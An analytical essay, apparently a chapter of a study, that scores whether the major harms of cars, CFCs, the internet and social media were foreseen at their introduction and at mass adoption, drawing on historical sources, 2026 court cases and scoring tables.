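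Like the fine particles from power stations, the pollutants in smog form in the air after the original gases have left their source. A chemist who tested a car's exhaust in 1900 would have found carbon monoxide but not smog, which also requires strong sunlight and many cars. Melosi's claim that smog was unforeseen therefore looks right, and it is hard to see how anyone in 1900 could have predicted it.

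People knew by the 1920s that exhaust was poisonous. In 1924, to reassure the American Medical Association about lead, a General Motors research director said that carbon monoxide would poison people long before the lead did. His remark shows that someone could already have warned the public about exhaust. Melosi says that critics in the 1910s and 1920s blamed cars for pollution, though he quotes nobody from the time who described the resulting illness.

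Manufacturers did little until the law forced them. In 1953 a Los Angeles official asked them whether they were working on emissions and got a vague reply. California required exhaust controls on new cars in 1966. By 1968 hydrocarbon emissions in Los Angeles had fallen by 12%, but nitrogen oxides had risen by 28% because the devices did not control them. California then required catalytic converters on 1975 models. Lead ruins the catalyst, so these cars needed unleaded petrol. Lead began to disappear from American petrol fifty years after Henderson's warning, partly because regulators were trying to reduce a different pollutant.

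### Places built around the car

The 1899 newspaper article predicted that motor traffic would make cities so pleasant that nobody would need to go to the country for rest and quiet. Cars instead helped people leave the city. American Heritage lists faster movement to the suburbs among the benefits that car enthusiasts had promised, and many people who moved no doubt saw it as a benefit.

The harm is that people come to need a car where homes, shops and workplaces are far apart. *The Road to Autopia*, an essay on American settlement before the Second World War, explains that cars first allowed these places to spread out, and the greater distances then made cars a necessity. Miner and colleagues describe how people who don't drive can become isolated and struggle to reach work or a doctor. The share of American children who walk or cycle to school fell from about 48% in the 1970s to 10.7%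 in 2017, partly because parents fear the traffic. Many governments also require each new building to have a minimum number of parking spaces, which often take up more land than the building.

Miner and colleagues report that early critics in Europe and North America objected to the rearrangement of streets and cities for cars, and they cite a work from 1925. Melosi lists suburban sprawl and the decline of city centres among the complaints of the 1910s and 1920s. This is a reasonable case that critics had named the problem by 1929, but neither source provides a dated statement that longer distances and dependence on cars reinforce each other. Planners did not treat the problem as a main danger. As late as 1958, the critic Lewis Mumford wrote that Americans who backed a 26-billion-dollar highway programme "hadn't the faintest notion of what they were doing".

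### The scores

Exhaust is hard to score as a single row because lead and the other pollutants have different results by 1929. Under the rule about precautions, warnings about lead do not count as warnings about smog, since unleaded cars would still have produced it. Miner and colleagues attribute roughly twice as many deaths a year to traffic-related air pollution as to lead from vehicles, so a strict scorer would mark the whole row as unforeseen at mass adoption. A generous scorer would mark it as foreseen because of Henderson's warning.

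| Harm | At introduction, 1886 | 1910 | At mass adoption, 1929 | Deciding document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Named and explained: probably. Ranked: arguable | Yes on all tests | Yes on all tests | British speed limit, described by Smithsonian Magazine; state speed laws by 1906, described by Flink |
| Exhaust, including lead | None known on any test | None known on any test | Lead: yes on all tests, though its rank fell in 1926. Other exhaust: named and explained arguable for carbon monoxide, no for smog; ranked none known | Conference of 1925 and city bans, described by Rosner and Markowitz |
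| Car-dependent land use | None known on any test | None known on any test | Named: probably. Explained: arguable. Ranked: no | Criticism of the 1920s, reported by Miner and colleagues and by Melosi |

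## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who had led the research on leaded petrol, also led General Motors' search for a safer refrigerant. Production of the new gas, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), began in December 1930, so 1930 is the year of introduction. Mass adoption is harder to date because CFCs went into so many products, but it had happened by the 1960s, when the US industry alone was worth $8 billion, according to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. Any mass-adoption date before 1974 gives the same scores.

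### A gas that neither burned nor poisoned

Dangerous refrigerants used in the 1920s included ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide. Midgley and his colleagues used a Belgian chemist's data on compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine to calculate that one compound, dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂, now called CFC-12), should boil at the right temperature for a refrigerant. Its toxicity was, according to EBSCO, "the great unknown".

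Midgley and his colleagues could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the gas was toxic. They made it with antimony trifluoride, and only one of Midgley's bottles of that ingredient was pure and dry. Salem Press reports that by luck he used that bottle first, and the gas did not harm the test animals. The impure ingredient also released toxic gases, so he might have dropped the idea if he had started with another bottle.

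The US Bureau of Mines also studied the gas, at Midgley's suggestion. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) recognised in *RI 3013 Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* that much of the public might breathe the vapour, and wrote that the developers had given health and explosion hazards "primary attention". One of their advisers was Emery Hayhurst, who had defended leaded petrol in 1925. This time the reassurance was correct about the hazards it covered, because CFCs have low toxicity and do not burn. According to Invention & Technology, Midgley took a vial of the refrigerant and a candle on stage at a chemists' meeting in 1930, inhaled the vapour and put out the flame with his breath.

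Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains why the same stability caused problems in the atmosphere. Most gases are removed from the lower atmosphere in one of three ways: sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine, rain washes out gases that dissolve easily, and oxidation destroys almost anything with a carbon-hydrogen bond. CFC-12 is colourless, barely dissolves in water and contains no hydrogen, so none of these processes removes it. It drifts for decades until some of it rises above most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split it. Midgley's team had looked for a compound that would not react with people or flames, and the inertness they wanted also kept CFC-12 from breaking down in the lower atmosphere.

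### What a chemist could have known in 1930

The European Environment Agency says that the harm from CFCs took society by surprise, but that some may argue people missed important clues before 1974. One clue was the ozone layer, which scientists understood earlier than the dates in Andrews suggest. Rowland (2006), in *Stratospheric ozone depletion*, describes how the chemist Hartley measured how ozone absorbs light in 1881. Ozone absorbed ultraviolet light at wavelengths shorter than 293 nanometres, and another scientist had already found that sunlight at the ground cuts off at the same wavelength. Hartley concluded that ozone was the filter and that most of it was high in the atmosphere.

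In the 1920s G. M. B. Dobson began measuring the amount of ozone overhead. In 1930 Sydney Chapman explained how it forms and disappears. Sunlight splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone. When ozone meets a loose oxygen atom, both turn back into ordinary oxygen:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

A well-read chemist in 1930 could therefore have known that the ozone layer existed, that it blocked ultraviolet light, and that a reaction was constantly removing some of the ozone. But nobody knew that traces of another substance could speed up that removal. Scientists proposed the first chain reaction of this kind, involving fragments of water vapour, in 1950 and found the one involving chlorine only in 1973. Without such a chain reaction, a chlorine atom would destroy about one ozone molecule and the harm would be trivial.

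Nobody in the 1930s could have detected the gas in the open air either, because James Lovelock did not design his detector until the late 1950s. There was also very little gas to find. According to *F for Forever*, industry was making thousands of times more CFCs by the 1970s than in the 1930s. About a million tons a year were escaping into the air by the mid-1970s, so 1930s output was probably no more than a few hundred tons a year.

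Ozone loss was therefore, for practical purposes, unforeseeable in 1930. Someone could usefully have asked where such a stable gas would end up, but asking that would not have been enough to identify a harm.

Ozone loss from CFCs probably became foreseeable by 1971, though nobody foresaw it for another three years. By then scientists had warned that nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft might destroy ozone through a similar chain, and the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates public fears about Concorde to 1970 and 1971. If the 1950 chain was a sufficient hint, people overlooked the danger for more than twenty years.

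### From a useful tracer to a warning

In 1970 Lovelock detected CFCs in air blowing into western Ireland from the Atlantic. He then found CFC-11 (CCl₃F) in every air sample from a voyage to Antarctica. According to Perfumer & Flavorist's *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, industry began and funded a programme on the environmental impact of CFCs between 1970 and 1974.

Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved* describes a 1971 meeting at which Lovelock compared figures with Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at Du Pont, the leading producer. The amount in the air was about equal to all that had ever escaped, so almost nothing was destroying the gas. Lovelock thought CFCs would be perfect for tracing air movements, and wrote in 1973 that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard". He assumed, as the refrigerant's makers had, that a gas that reacted with nothing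 was harmless.

Sherwood Rowland, a specialist in radioactive chemicals at the University of California, heard about the two matching figures and wondered what eventually happened to the gas. In 1973 he added the question to his yearly proposal to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which agreed on condition that he move money from his existing work. Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, chose the problem from several on offer. Neither had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry.

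They first ruled out the known ways of removing a gas from the lower atmosphere. They then calculated that an average molecule of CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years, until ultraviolet light at a height of 25 kilometres or more knocked off a chlorine atom:

CCl₃F + ultraviolet light → CCl₂F + Cl

At first they estimated that the effect on ozone would be negligible. The estimate changed when they worked out what the chlorine atom did next:

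Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together these two steps have the same effect as Chapman's reaction, but they free the chlorine atom to start again. One atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Stolarski and Cicerone had already found the chain while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Molina and Rowland connected it to chlorofluorocarbons, which people were releasing by the million tons. According to Rowland, other laboratories had already measured the reaction rates he and Molina needed, so the main thing missing in 1973 was someone to ask the question.

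In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. A year later, balloons collected air samples from the stratosphere, which showed that the amount of CFC-11 fell with height almost exactly as they had calculated. By 1995, the best estimate of CFC-11's lifetime in the atmosphere was 50 years, within their original range.

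### The hole over Antarctica

Scientists predicted a gradual loss of ozone. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that ozone would fall by 6% to 7.5% if emissions stayed at their 1973 level. Willi and colleagues say scientists expected no noticeable loss until the middle of the twenty-first century. Some of the early alarm had faded by the mid-1980s. Mills, in *The Ozone Issue*, concluded after a decade of research that the total human effect on ozone was "probably less than originally feared".

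In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. In the 1960s the October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units, a measure of total ozone overhead, but by 1984 it was below 200. Rowland calls this the "greatest surprise" of the story.

Much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. During the Antarctic winter, circling winds trap the air in darkness, and it cools to about −80 °C, cold enough for clouds of ice and nitric acid to form. The two compounds react on the cloud particles to produce chlorine gas and hypochlorous acid, which sunlight breaks apart in spring. The clouds also keep in their particles the nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again.

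The 1974 chain hardly works there, because the lower polar stratosphere contains few loose oxygen atoms. Another chain takes over, in which two ClO molecules join and sunlight then splits the pair, freeing both chlorine atoms to attack more ozone. Overall, two ozone molecules become three oxygen molecules:

2 O₃ → 3 O₂

Molina and Rowland had calculated only reactions between gases, and had pointed out in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Nobody knew how much this omission mattered. Dobson had recognised from the first Halley Bay measurements in the 1950s that air was trapped over Antarctica in winter.

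Some scientists suspected a natural change in the winds or temperature instead. Research flights from Chile in 1987 made that very hard to believe. On 23 August the vortex, the ring of trapped air, contained a lot of ClO, but its ozone was still almost normal. By 16 September about two thirds of the ozone had gone, and ozone was lower wherever ClO was higher.

The 1974 warning was therefore right about the cause but did not predict where, in what season or how quickly the worst loss would occur. Under the rule about precautions, it still counts as foreseeing the Antarctic hole, though only narrowly. Rowland and Molina asked for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. Such sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, so a worldwide ban would have removed more than half of the emissions.

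### Thirteen years to a treaty

American consumers began boycotting spray cans, and the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted CFC propellants in the late 1970s. EBSCO says uncertain predictions and the lack of direct evidence kept most other countries from acting. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as manufacturers used CFCs to clean circuit boards and cool cars.

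Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework for later rules, in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. Its negotiators did not wait for the strongest evidence, which came from a research flight that same month. Governments later agreed to a complete phase-out, which the major industrial countries had to finish by 1996.

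The treaty came 13 years after the warning, which was quick compared with the 33 years between Lucy Deane's report on asbestos and Britain's dust controls. But CFCs had been on sale for 57 years by the time of the treaty. The concentration of CFC-11 in the northern hemisphere rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 250 in 1987. Because CFCs last so long, Rowland expected the Antarctic ozone losses to continue until at least the middle of this century.

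Willi and colleagues argue that substitutes for most sprays already existed in 1975 and that earlier action would have made the ozone hole smaller. They don't call the delay unreasonable, because scientists still disagreed and nobody had worked out the costs.

The US government estimates from modelling that the treaty will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from it in the United States alone. In a 2001 preface, the European Environment Agency expected some thousands of extra skin cancers over the next fifty years from the damage already done. Ozone loss therefore counts as a dominant harm largely because of what would have happened without the treaty.

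Luck also limited the damage. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that mankind had been "very lucky". Bromine is about 50 times as efficient as chlorine at destroying ozone, so a popular bromine-based refrigerant could have done far more damage before anyone investigated.

### The greenhouse effect and the scores

In 1975 Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases and warned that they would rival carbon dioxide as a cause of climate change if emissions continued unchecked. Over a century, a ton of CFC-12 warms the Earth about as much as 10,300 tons of carbon dioxide.

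The warming caused by CFCs was arguably easier to foresee than ozone loss, because a laboratory in the 1930s could have repeated Tyndall's infrared measurements with CFC-12. The result would have looked unimportant while production was so small, and nobody is known to have raised the possibility of warming before 1975. Even the Montreal Protocol did not account for the climate benefit, although Willi and colleagues report that it cut greenhouse emissions by five times as much as full compliance with the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would have.

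"None known" is better supported here than for electricity, because Lovelock had the best measurements in the world in 1973 and still could not conceive of a hazard. The failures to foresee the two harms are not fully independent, however, because anyone who had asked in 1960 how long CFCs stay in the air would have taken the first step towards finding both.

| Harm | At introduction, 1930 | At mass adoption, 1960s | First passed | Deciding document |
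|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | None known on any test | None known on any test | Named and explained: 1974. Ranked: 1977 | Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper; the National Academy's 1976 report and the US aerosol rules of 1977, described by Lawrence Hall of Science |
| Greenhouse effect | None known on any test | None known on any test | Named and explained: 1975. Ranked: none known by 1987 | Ramanathan's 1975 paper, described by Willi and colleagues |

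## The internet and social media

Engineers warned about break-ins on shared computers before the internet existed, so the choice of dates matters less than usual. In the scores, the internet's introduction is 1995, when the US government gave up its ownership of the American part and consumer use took off, according to Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*. Mass adoption came around 2001. For social media, introduction is 2004, when Facebook opened to students at Harvard, and mass adoption is about 2011, when roughly half of American adults used a social network.

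### Break-ins on shared computers

By the mid-1960s several people could share one large computer, each working at a terminal on a telephone line. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, presented *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) at a computer conference. In it, he went through a shared computer system part by part and asked how information could leak from each.

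Ware listed dangers that are still familiar. Somebody could steal a file or use the machine to copy it. Eavesdroppers could tap the lines or pick up radiation from the processor. An operator could replace the program that controlled access with a rigged one, and a user could alter the software to give himself a hidden way in. Ware asked how a business could know that its supplier had not left a secret entrance in the software. He expected networks to become international, and wondered whether a foreign government would one day use its professionals against a commercial network.

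Ware probably underestimated the scale of the problem. He thought attackers would find it difficult to use the same resources against a company that foreign agents were presumed to use against governments, though he added that one resourceful person could be just as dangerous. As with car crashes, a harm still counts as foreseen if its scale was underestimated.

Some of these attacks were happening by 1973 on the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, a short memo to other engineers on the network, Metcalfe (1973) complained that people chose passwords such as their first names or a run of neighbouring keys. Anyone could dial in without identifying themselves, using telephone numbers that were easy to find. In the previous few weeks, at least two major computers had crashed in suspicious circumstances, and two high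 school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password of a third.

Another weakness was that a computer on the ARPANET had to read every message anyone sent it. In *On the Junk Mail Problem*, Postel (1975) pointed out that a faulty machine could flood another with messages and leave it no time for its own users. He called this a "denial of service", now the term for a common type of deliberate attack. But Postel was thinking of machines that were malfunctioning or annoying, so he described the harm without describing how someone might cause it on purpose. He proposed letting a computer tell the network to drop messages from a named source, which would do little against an attack from thousands of sources at once.

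Ware's paper is enough evidence that computer crime meets the naming and explanation criteria. Computer crime also meets the ranking criterion, because several countries had made breaking into computers a crime by 1995.

### Why the weaknesses stayed

Remedies were available for most of these problems. Ware mentioned passwords that work only once and suggested that the central computer could encode messages before sending them. Postel described two ways to block a sender. Yet guessable passwords and unwanted messages are still a nuisance half a century later.

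Ware gave the most convincing reason. He expected an outsider attacking information and an owner protecting it to each spend as much as it was worth to them. Owners would ask for protection only against the threats they could see, so they would accept much simpler protection than the best available.

His reasoning leaves out losses to the people whose details are in the files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $500,000 a year and removes a 10% yearly chance of a theft that would cost the company $1 million and its customers $9 million. The safeguard would save the company only $100,000 a year on average, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If the customers' losses are included, the average saving is $1 million a year, twice what the safeguard costs. A company can therefore understand the risk and still leave the weakness in place.

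Nobody was in charge of the whole network, either. A military system had a security officer and users subject to discipline, but Ware noted that a commercial network might serve many companies with no common authority, and that its designers could not rely on users' good will. Metcalfe wrote that sites were used to controlling physical access to their machines and had not yet taken enough precautions against remote users. He also noticed a "lingering affection" for the challenge of breaking into systems, even though everyone knew it was easy.

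Postel's proposal required changing the rules by which every computer exchanged messages with the small machine that connected it to the network. Such a change is manageable with a few dozen sites but becomes harder with each new one. A weakness that seemed tolerable in 1975 could therefore be hard to remove by the time criminals had a strong motive to exploit it.

### Records, advertisers and privacy

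Early warnings about privacy focused on governments and their files. Alan Westin, a professor at Columbia University, published *Privacy and Freedom* in 1967. A passage quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes people leaving "documentary fingerprints and footprints" in computer storage, which might give the government more power than armies of investigators could. Ware mentioned recent congressional hearings about a "big brother" with massive computer files. A 1973 US government report, reproduced by the privacy campaign group EPIC, discussed the dangers of keeping personal records on computers.

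Under the rule about precautions, warnings about private business matter most, because a law against government databases would not have stopped companies from tracking their customers. According to IAPP's *Alan Westin's 'Privacy and Freedom' celebrates anniversary of release* (2022), Westin warned that private institutions as well as officials might soon be able to look up intimate details of Americans' lives by pressing a button. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) warned that a company running a data bank for profit might neither know nor care what its clients did with the data. He wanted safeguards in place before such data banks became widespread, and thought this might need government regulation.

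The closest early description of commercial tracking comes from a study of videotex, a two-way service that would bring text to a screen in the home. The Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, did the study for the National Science Foundation. A New York Times report from June 1982, copied in the HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982), an online discussion list, summarizes the findings. The researchers expected 40% of American households to have videotex by the end of the century, and thought how fast it spread would depend mainly on whether advertisers subsidized it. They also warned that videotex would "carry a stream of information out of the home" about what people did and liked.

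Together, those two predictions come close to describing the business of much of the modern internet, where advertisers pay for the service and want to know about its users. Videotex failed, but Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* notes that about a quarter of Americans were online in 1998, using the internet for many of the same things. One reader of the discussion list, Lauren Weinstein, had objected that advertisers wanted better displays than the text services offered, so users would probably have to pay. He was right about videotex, and if the internet had developed the same way, there would have been less reason to track people.

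A case that reached a New Mexico jury in September 2026 illustrates the early warnings. A personality quiz on Facebook had harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles, and its maker sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, for targeted advertising. ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026) reports that the jury found more than 43 million violations of state consumer law. In October a judge ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to pay $25 billion, and the company said it would appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). In 1970 Ware had worried about this kind of buyer, and in 1982 the videotex researchers warned of manipulation "for political or economic gain".

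Early forecasters also ranked the loss of privacy as a major problem. The 1973 government committee treated it as a serious danger of computer records, and the 1982 researchers listed privacy, unequal access and consumer protection as the three problems they expected to grow, according to Education Week (1982).

### Four thousand predictions

By the early 1990s, so many people were making predictions about the internet that someone was likely to mention almost any harm. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements by 1,000 people from between 1990 and 1995. A single prediction of a harm is therefore weak evidence that society foresaw it.

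The database is more useful as a record of which subjects came up often. Its compilers needed separate headings for crime, fraud and terrorism, for viruses and worms, for hackers, for privacy and surveillance, for pornography, and for "social withdrawal/addiction". They gathered the material in 2003, before Facebook existed, so later arguments about teenagers and social media can't have prompted that last heading.

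There were also many bad predictions. *Imagining the internet* (Anderson, 2005) collects forecasts from the same years that include the death of privacy, the end of the current idea of property, world peace, and human extinction after a takeover by intelligent machines. The videotex researchers thought networks of voters might replace America's two parties with hundreds of lists of candidates.

### From strangers and bad content to product design

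Parents in the first years of social media worried about sexual predators, bullying and what their children revealed to strangers. Earlier concern about children online had centred on what they might see. One prediction from the 1990s, preserved by Elon University, was that pornography and violence would end up being controlled in the home, with parents taking more responsibility for what their children viewed.

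The fear of predators was justified. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). In August a judge in the state ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to the Associated Press's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

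Later complaints have been about how the services themselves work. Plaintiffs blame endless feeds, videos that play automatically and notifications that draw users back. Blocking strangers or filtering pornography would not prevent this kind of harm, so it differs from the harms people first feared.

In 2004 Elon University and its partners asked a panel of experts to react to a more optimistic prediction, that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and so increase trust in society. The organisers wrote the prediction to provoke discussion and did not endorse it.

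### Does social media harm adolescents' mental health?

Some of the strongest evidence that social media can cause harm comes from college students, who are slightly older than most adolescents. Facebook reached American colleges in stages, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges where Facebook had arrived with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. If depression rose by three percentage points in the first group and one in the second, the estimated effect of Facebook would be two points. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without Facebook.

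Mental health got worse where Facebook arrived, and more students reported that poor mental health was affecting their academic work. Press accounts differ on the size of the effect. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) gives increases of 9% for depression and 12% for generalised anxiety disorder, while *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* (The Times of Israel) gives 7% for depression and 20% for anxiety. These are relative increases, so a 9% rise would raise a depression rate from 10% to 10.9%.

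The statistics blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook in those years had profiles and lists of friends but no feed and no general photo sharing. The study therefore provides little evidence about endless scrolling. It does suggest that the harm can occur without it, perhaps because students compared themselves unfavourably with others, which Todesco considers the likely cause.

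Experiments can test the current services by asking people to use them less. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with a total of 1,491 participants. It adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found that cutting down or stopping reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.41). With an effect of that size, the average person who cut down would have milder symptoms than about 60% of those who did not. But participants knew whether they had cut down, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did.

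Studies that follow adolescents over several years also find a link. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* tracked 1,195 young people in Melbourne. It reports that high levels of depressive symptoms were more common a year later among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one hour, a difference of 6.3 in every 100. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.

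*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 pupils in London. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social networks at age 11 or 12 had 1.47 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15, compared with those who spent half an hour or less. An increase of that size in the odds would raise a 20% risk to about 27%. Neither study randomly assigned children to use social media, so something else, such as trouble at home, could have led to both heavy use and later symptoms.

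Sceptics stress that digital technology use explains little of the variation in well-being. *Connected but at Risk*, a review of psychiatric research, describes analyses of several large datasets using many different combinations of measures and controls. In those analyses, digital technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. The review also describes a diary study that used social media time recorded by participants' devices and found no consistent link with body dissatisfaction.

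Technology use that explains only 0.4% of the variation in well-being can still be linked to poor well-being in many people. That share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If heavy and light users each made up half of a population, well-being were normally distributed, and 20% of light users had poor well-being, that correlation could mean that almost 24% of heavy users did. The correlation alone does not show that the technology caused the difference.

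Other researchers report much larger correlations. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents* combined 24 studies and found an average of about 0.21, but nearly all the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Differences in what researchers measure probably explain some of the gap, since compulsive use can be a problem in a way that ordinary use is not. The wider literature is also weak. Of the 84 studies in *Time Out*, a review of measures other than time spent, 61 observed people only once and 70 recruited whoever was convenient.

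Social media probably harms adolescents' mental health slightly on average, and harms some users more. Even a small average effect matters when so many people are exposed. If the whole Melbourne difference were causal, 63,000 more of every million heavy users would have high depressive symptoms than if they had used social media for less than an hour a day.

### What the courts found

In a non-unanimous verdict in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said that using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had worsened her mental health. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors found both companies negligent and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. They also found that the companies knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to give adequate warning.

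Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that Kaley's lawyers had to prove the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems. Social media did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. Meta argued that her problems came from a turbulent home life. The judge told jurors to disregard the content she had seen, because American law generally protects companies from liability for what other people post. The case therefore depended on how the platforms were designed.

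In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July the companies appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). In August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory. The next test cases never reached a verdict. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, was the last defendant to settle in the second Los Angeles trial, on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

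These outcomes are better evidence of legal risk than of how many adolescents social media has harmed. The verdict concerned one person, and companies can have good reasons to settle a claim they dispute. Sources close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company settled with one plaintiff for business reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). The finding that the companies knew of the danger doesn't raise the score for foresight either, because under the rule about company secrets their knowledge counts only from the day it became public.

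### Incitement and disinformation

The videotex researchers described part of this problem 22 years before Facebook. In the passages Pew Research Center quotes, they imagined news bulletins limited to the topics each household cared about, with no need "to present information in an objective fashion". They also expected people to form groups around shared interests, which they thought might break down ties with traditional peers. Together with their warning about political manipulation, this is a recognisable account of how people might end up with different versions of the news.

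The warning's main omission was that users would spread falsehoods themselves. The researchers expected professional "gatekeepers" to monitor politicians and companies and release information selectively. Their warning might have led to rules for the gatekeepers, but those rules would not have stopped a rumour that millions of people passed to one another. Disinformation would still pass on naming, and perhaps on explanation, under generous scoring, but it would fail on both under strict scoring because the warning was about a different kind of service.

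There is even less evidence that people foresaw incitement to violence. The researchers warned about manipulation, but not about crowds attacking their neighbours. Elon University's database has headings for terrorism and for peacekeeping and warfare, but none for incitement, and a heading alone doesn't show that anyone predicted the harm.

The damage is also hard to measure. A person who joins a mob may have seen a false post, heard the same story from a friend and already hated the victims, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the post. Courts have not had to answer that question. In the New Mexico privacy case, the state also accused Facebook of letting violent or inaccurate content proliferate. ETV Bharat reports that jurors found the state had not proved that the company made false claims about removing harmful content, although The Korea Times says the later penalty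 partly concerned its handling of hate speech. The trial was about whether Facebook had deceived its users, so it could not settle how much violence or false belief the service had caused. A later section covers disinformation made with AI, which raises similar measurement problems.

### Scoring a disputed harm

Leaving out every disputed harm would bias the estimate towards older technologies and towards injuries that are easy to count. Counting each one in full would treat an open question as settled. A compromise is to give each harm a weight *w* between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that it is real and large enough to be dominant. If *m* is 1 for a harm that people missed and 0 for one they foresaw, the miss rate is

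miss rate = Σ(w × m) / Σw

If people had missed five of ten settled harms and also one disputed harm, the share of harms missed would be 50% without the disputed harm, 55% with it at full weight and 52% with it at half weight. One disputed harm makes little difference in a set of this size, so there is no need to argue over a weight of 0.5 or 0.6. Half weight seems reasonable for both of the social media harms.

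The weight should not affect the tests of foresight, which depend only on what people had written by the date in question. If a harm turns out not to exist, it is removed from the calculation, and any early warnings about it count as false alarms.

Whether an early warning counts as foreseeing the harm can depend on the cause of the harm, which is disputed. If social media harms adolescents mainly through compulsive use, then a warning about internet addiction from the early 1990s called for roughly the right precaution, which was to limit use. Limits on compulsive use would prevent less of the harm if the main cause is comparison with other people, because someone can feel inferior after ten minutes online. A scorer should report the result under each explanation until the evidence favours one.

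This makes it arguable whether anyone had named the harm to adolescents' mental health in 2004. By 2011 researchers had more clearly named it, since the studies in *Time Out* go back to 2006 and show that they were already asking about it in public. Whether they had explained it is still arguable, because asking whether two things are linked is different from identifying the right cause.

### The scores

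| Harm | At introduction | At mass adoption | Deciding document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | 1995: yes on all tests | 2001: yes on all tests | Ware's paper of 1967; Metcalfe's memo of 1973 |
| Loss of privacy | 1995: yes on all tests | 2001: yes on all tests | Westin's book of 1967, quoted by IAPP; the 1982 videotex study, reported in the HUMAN-NETS Digest |
| Harm to adolescents' mental health (disputed, half weight) | 2004: Named: arguable. Explained: arguable. Ranked: none known | 2011: Named: yes. Explained: arguable. Ranked: none known | Predictions of addiction from 1990–1995, listed by Elon University; early studies counted in *Time Out* |
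| Incitement and disinformation (disputed, half weight) | 2004: False beliefs: named and explained arguable, ranked none known. Violence: none known on any test | 2011: the same | The 1982 videotex study, quoted by Pew Research Center |

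## Turning the cases into a rate

Between 17% and 67% of the dominant harms had gone unnamed, depending on the date used and how strict the scoring is. The range is wide mainly because many of the scores are arguable.

In the table below, "?" marks an arguable score, and "no" means either that the harm clearly failed the test or that no early record of it is known. Scores of "probably" count as "yes". Coal use began long before Huzar wrote, so warming gets "no" on every test at introduction. At mass adoption, it gets the scores for 1950.

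| Harm | Named at introduction | Explained at introduction | Ranked at introduction | Named at mass adoption | Explained at mass adoption | Ranked at mass adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock and fire | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power-station pollution | No | No | No | Yes | ? | No |
| Dependence on electricity supply | No | No | No | ? | ? | No |
| Warming from fossil fuels | No | No | No | ? | ? | No |
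| Car crashes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
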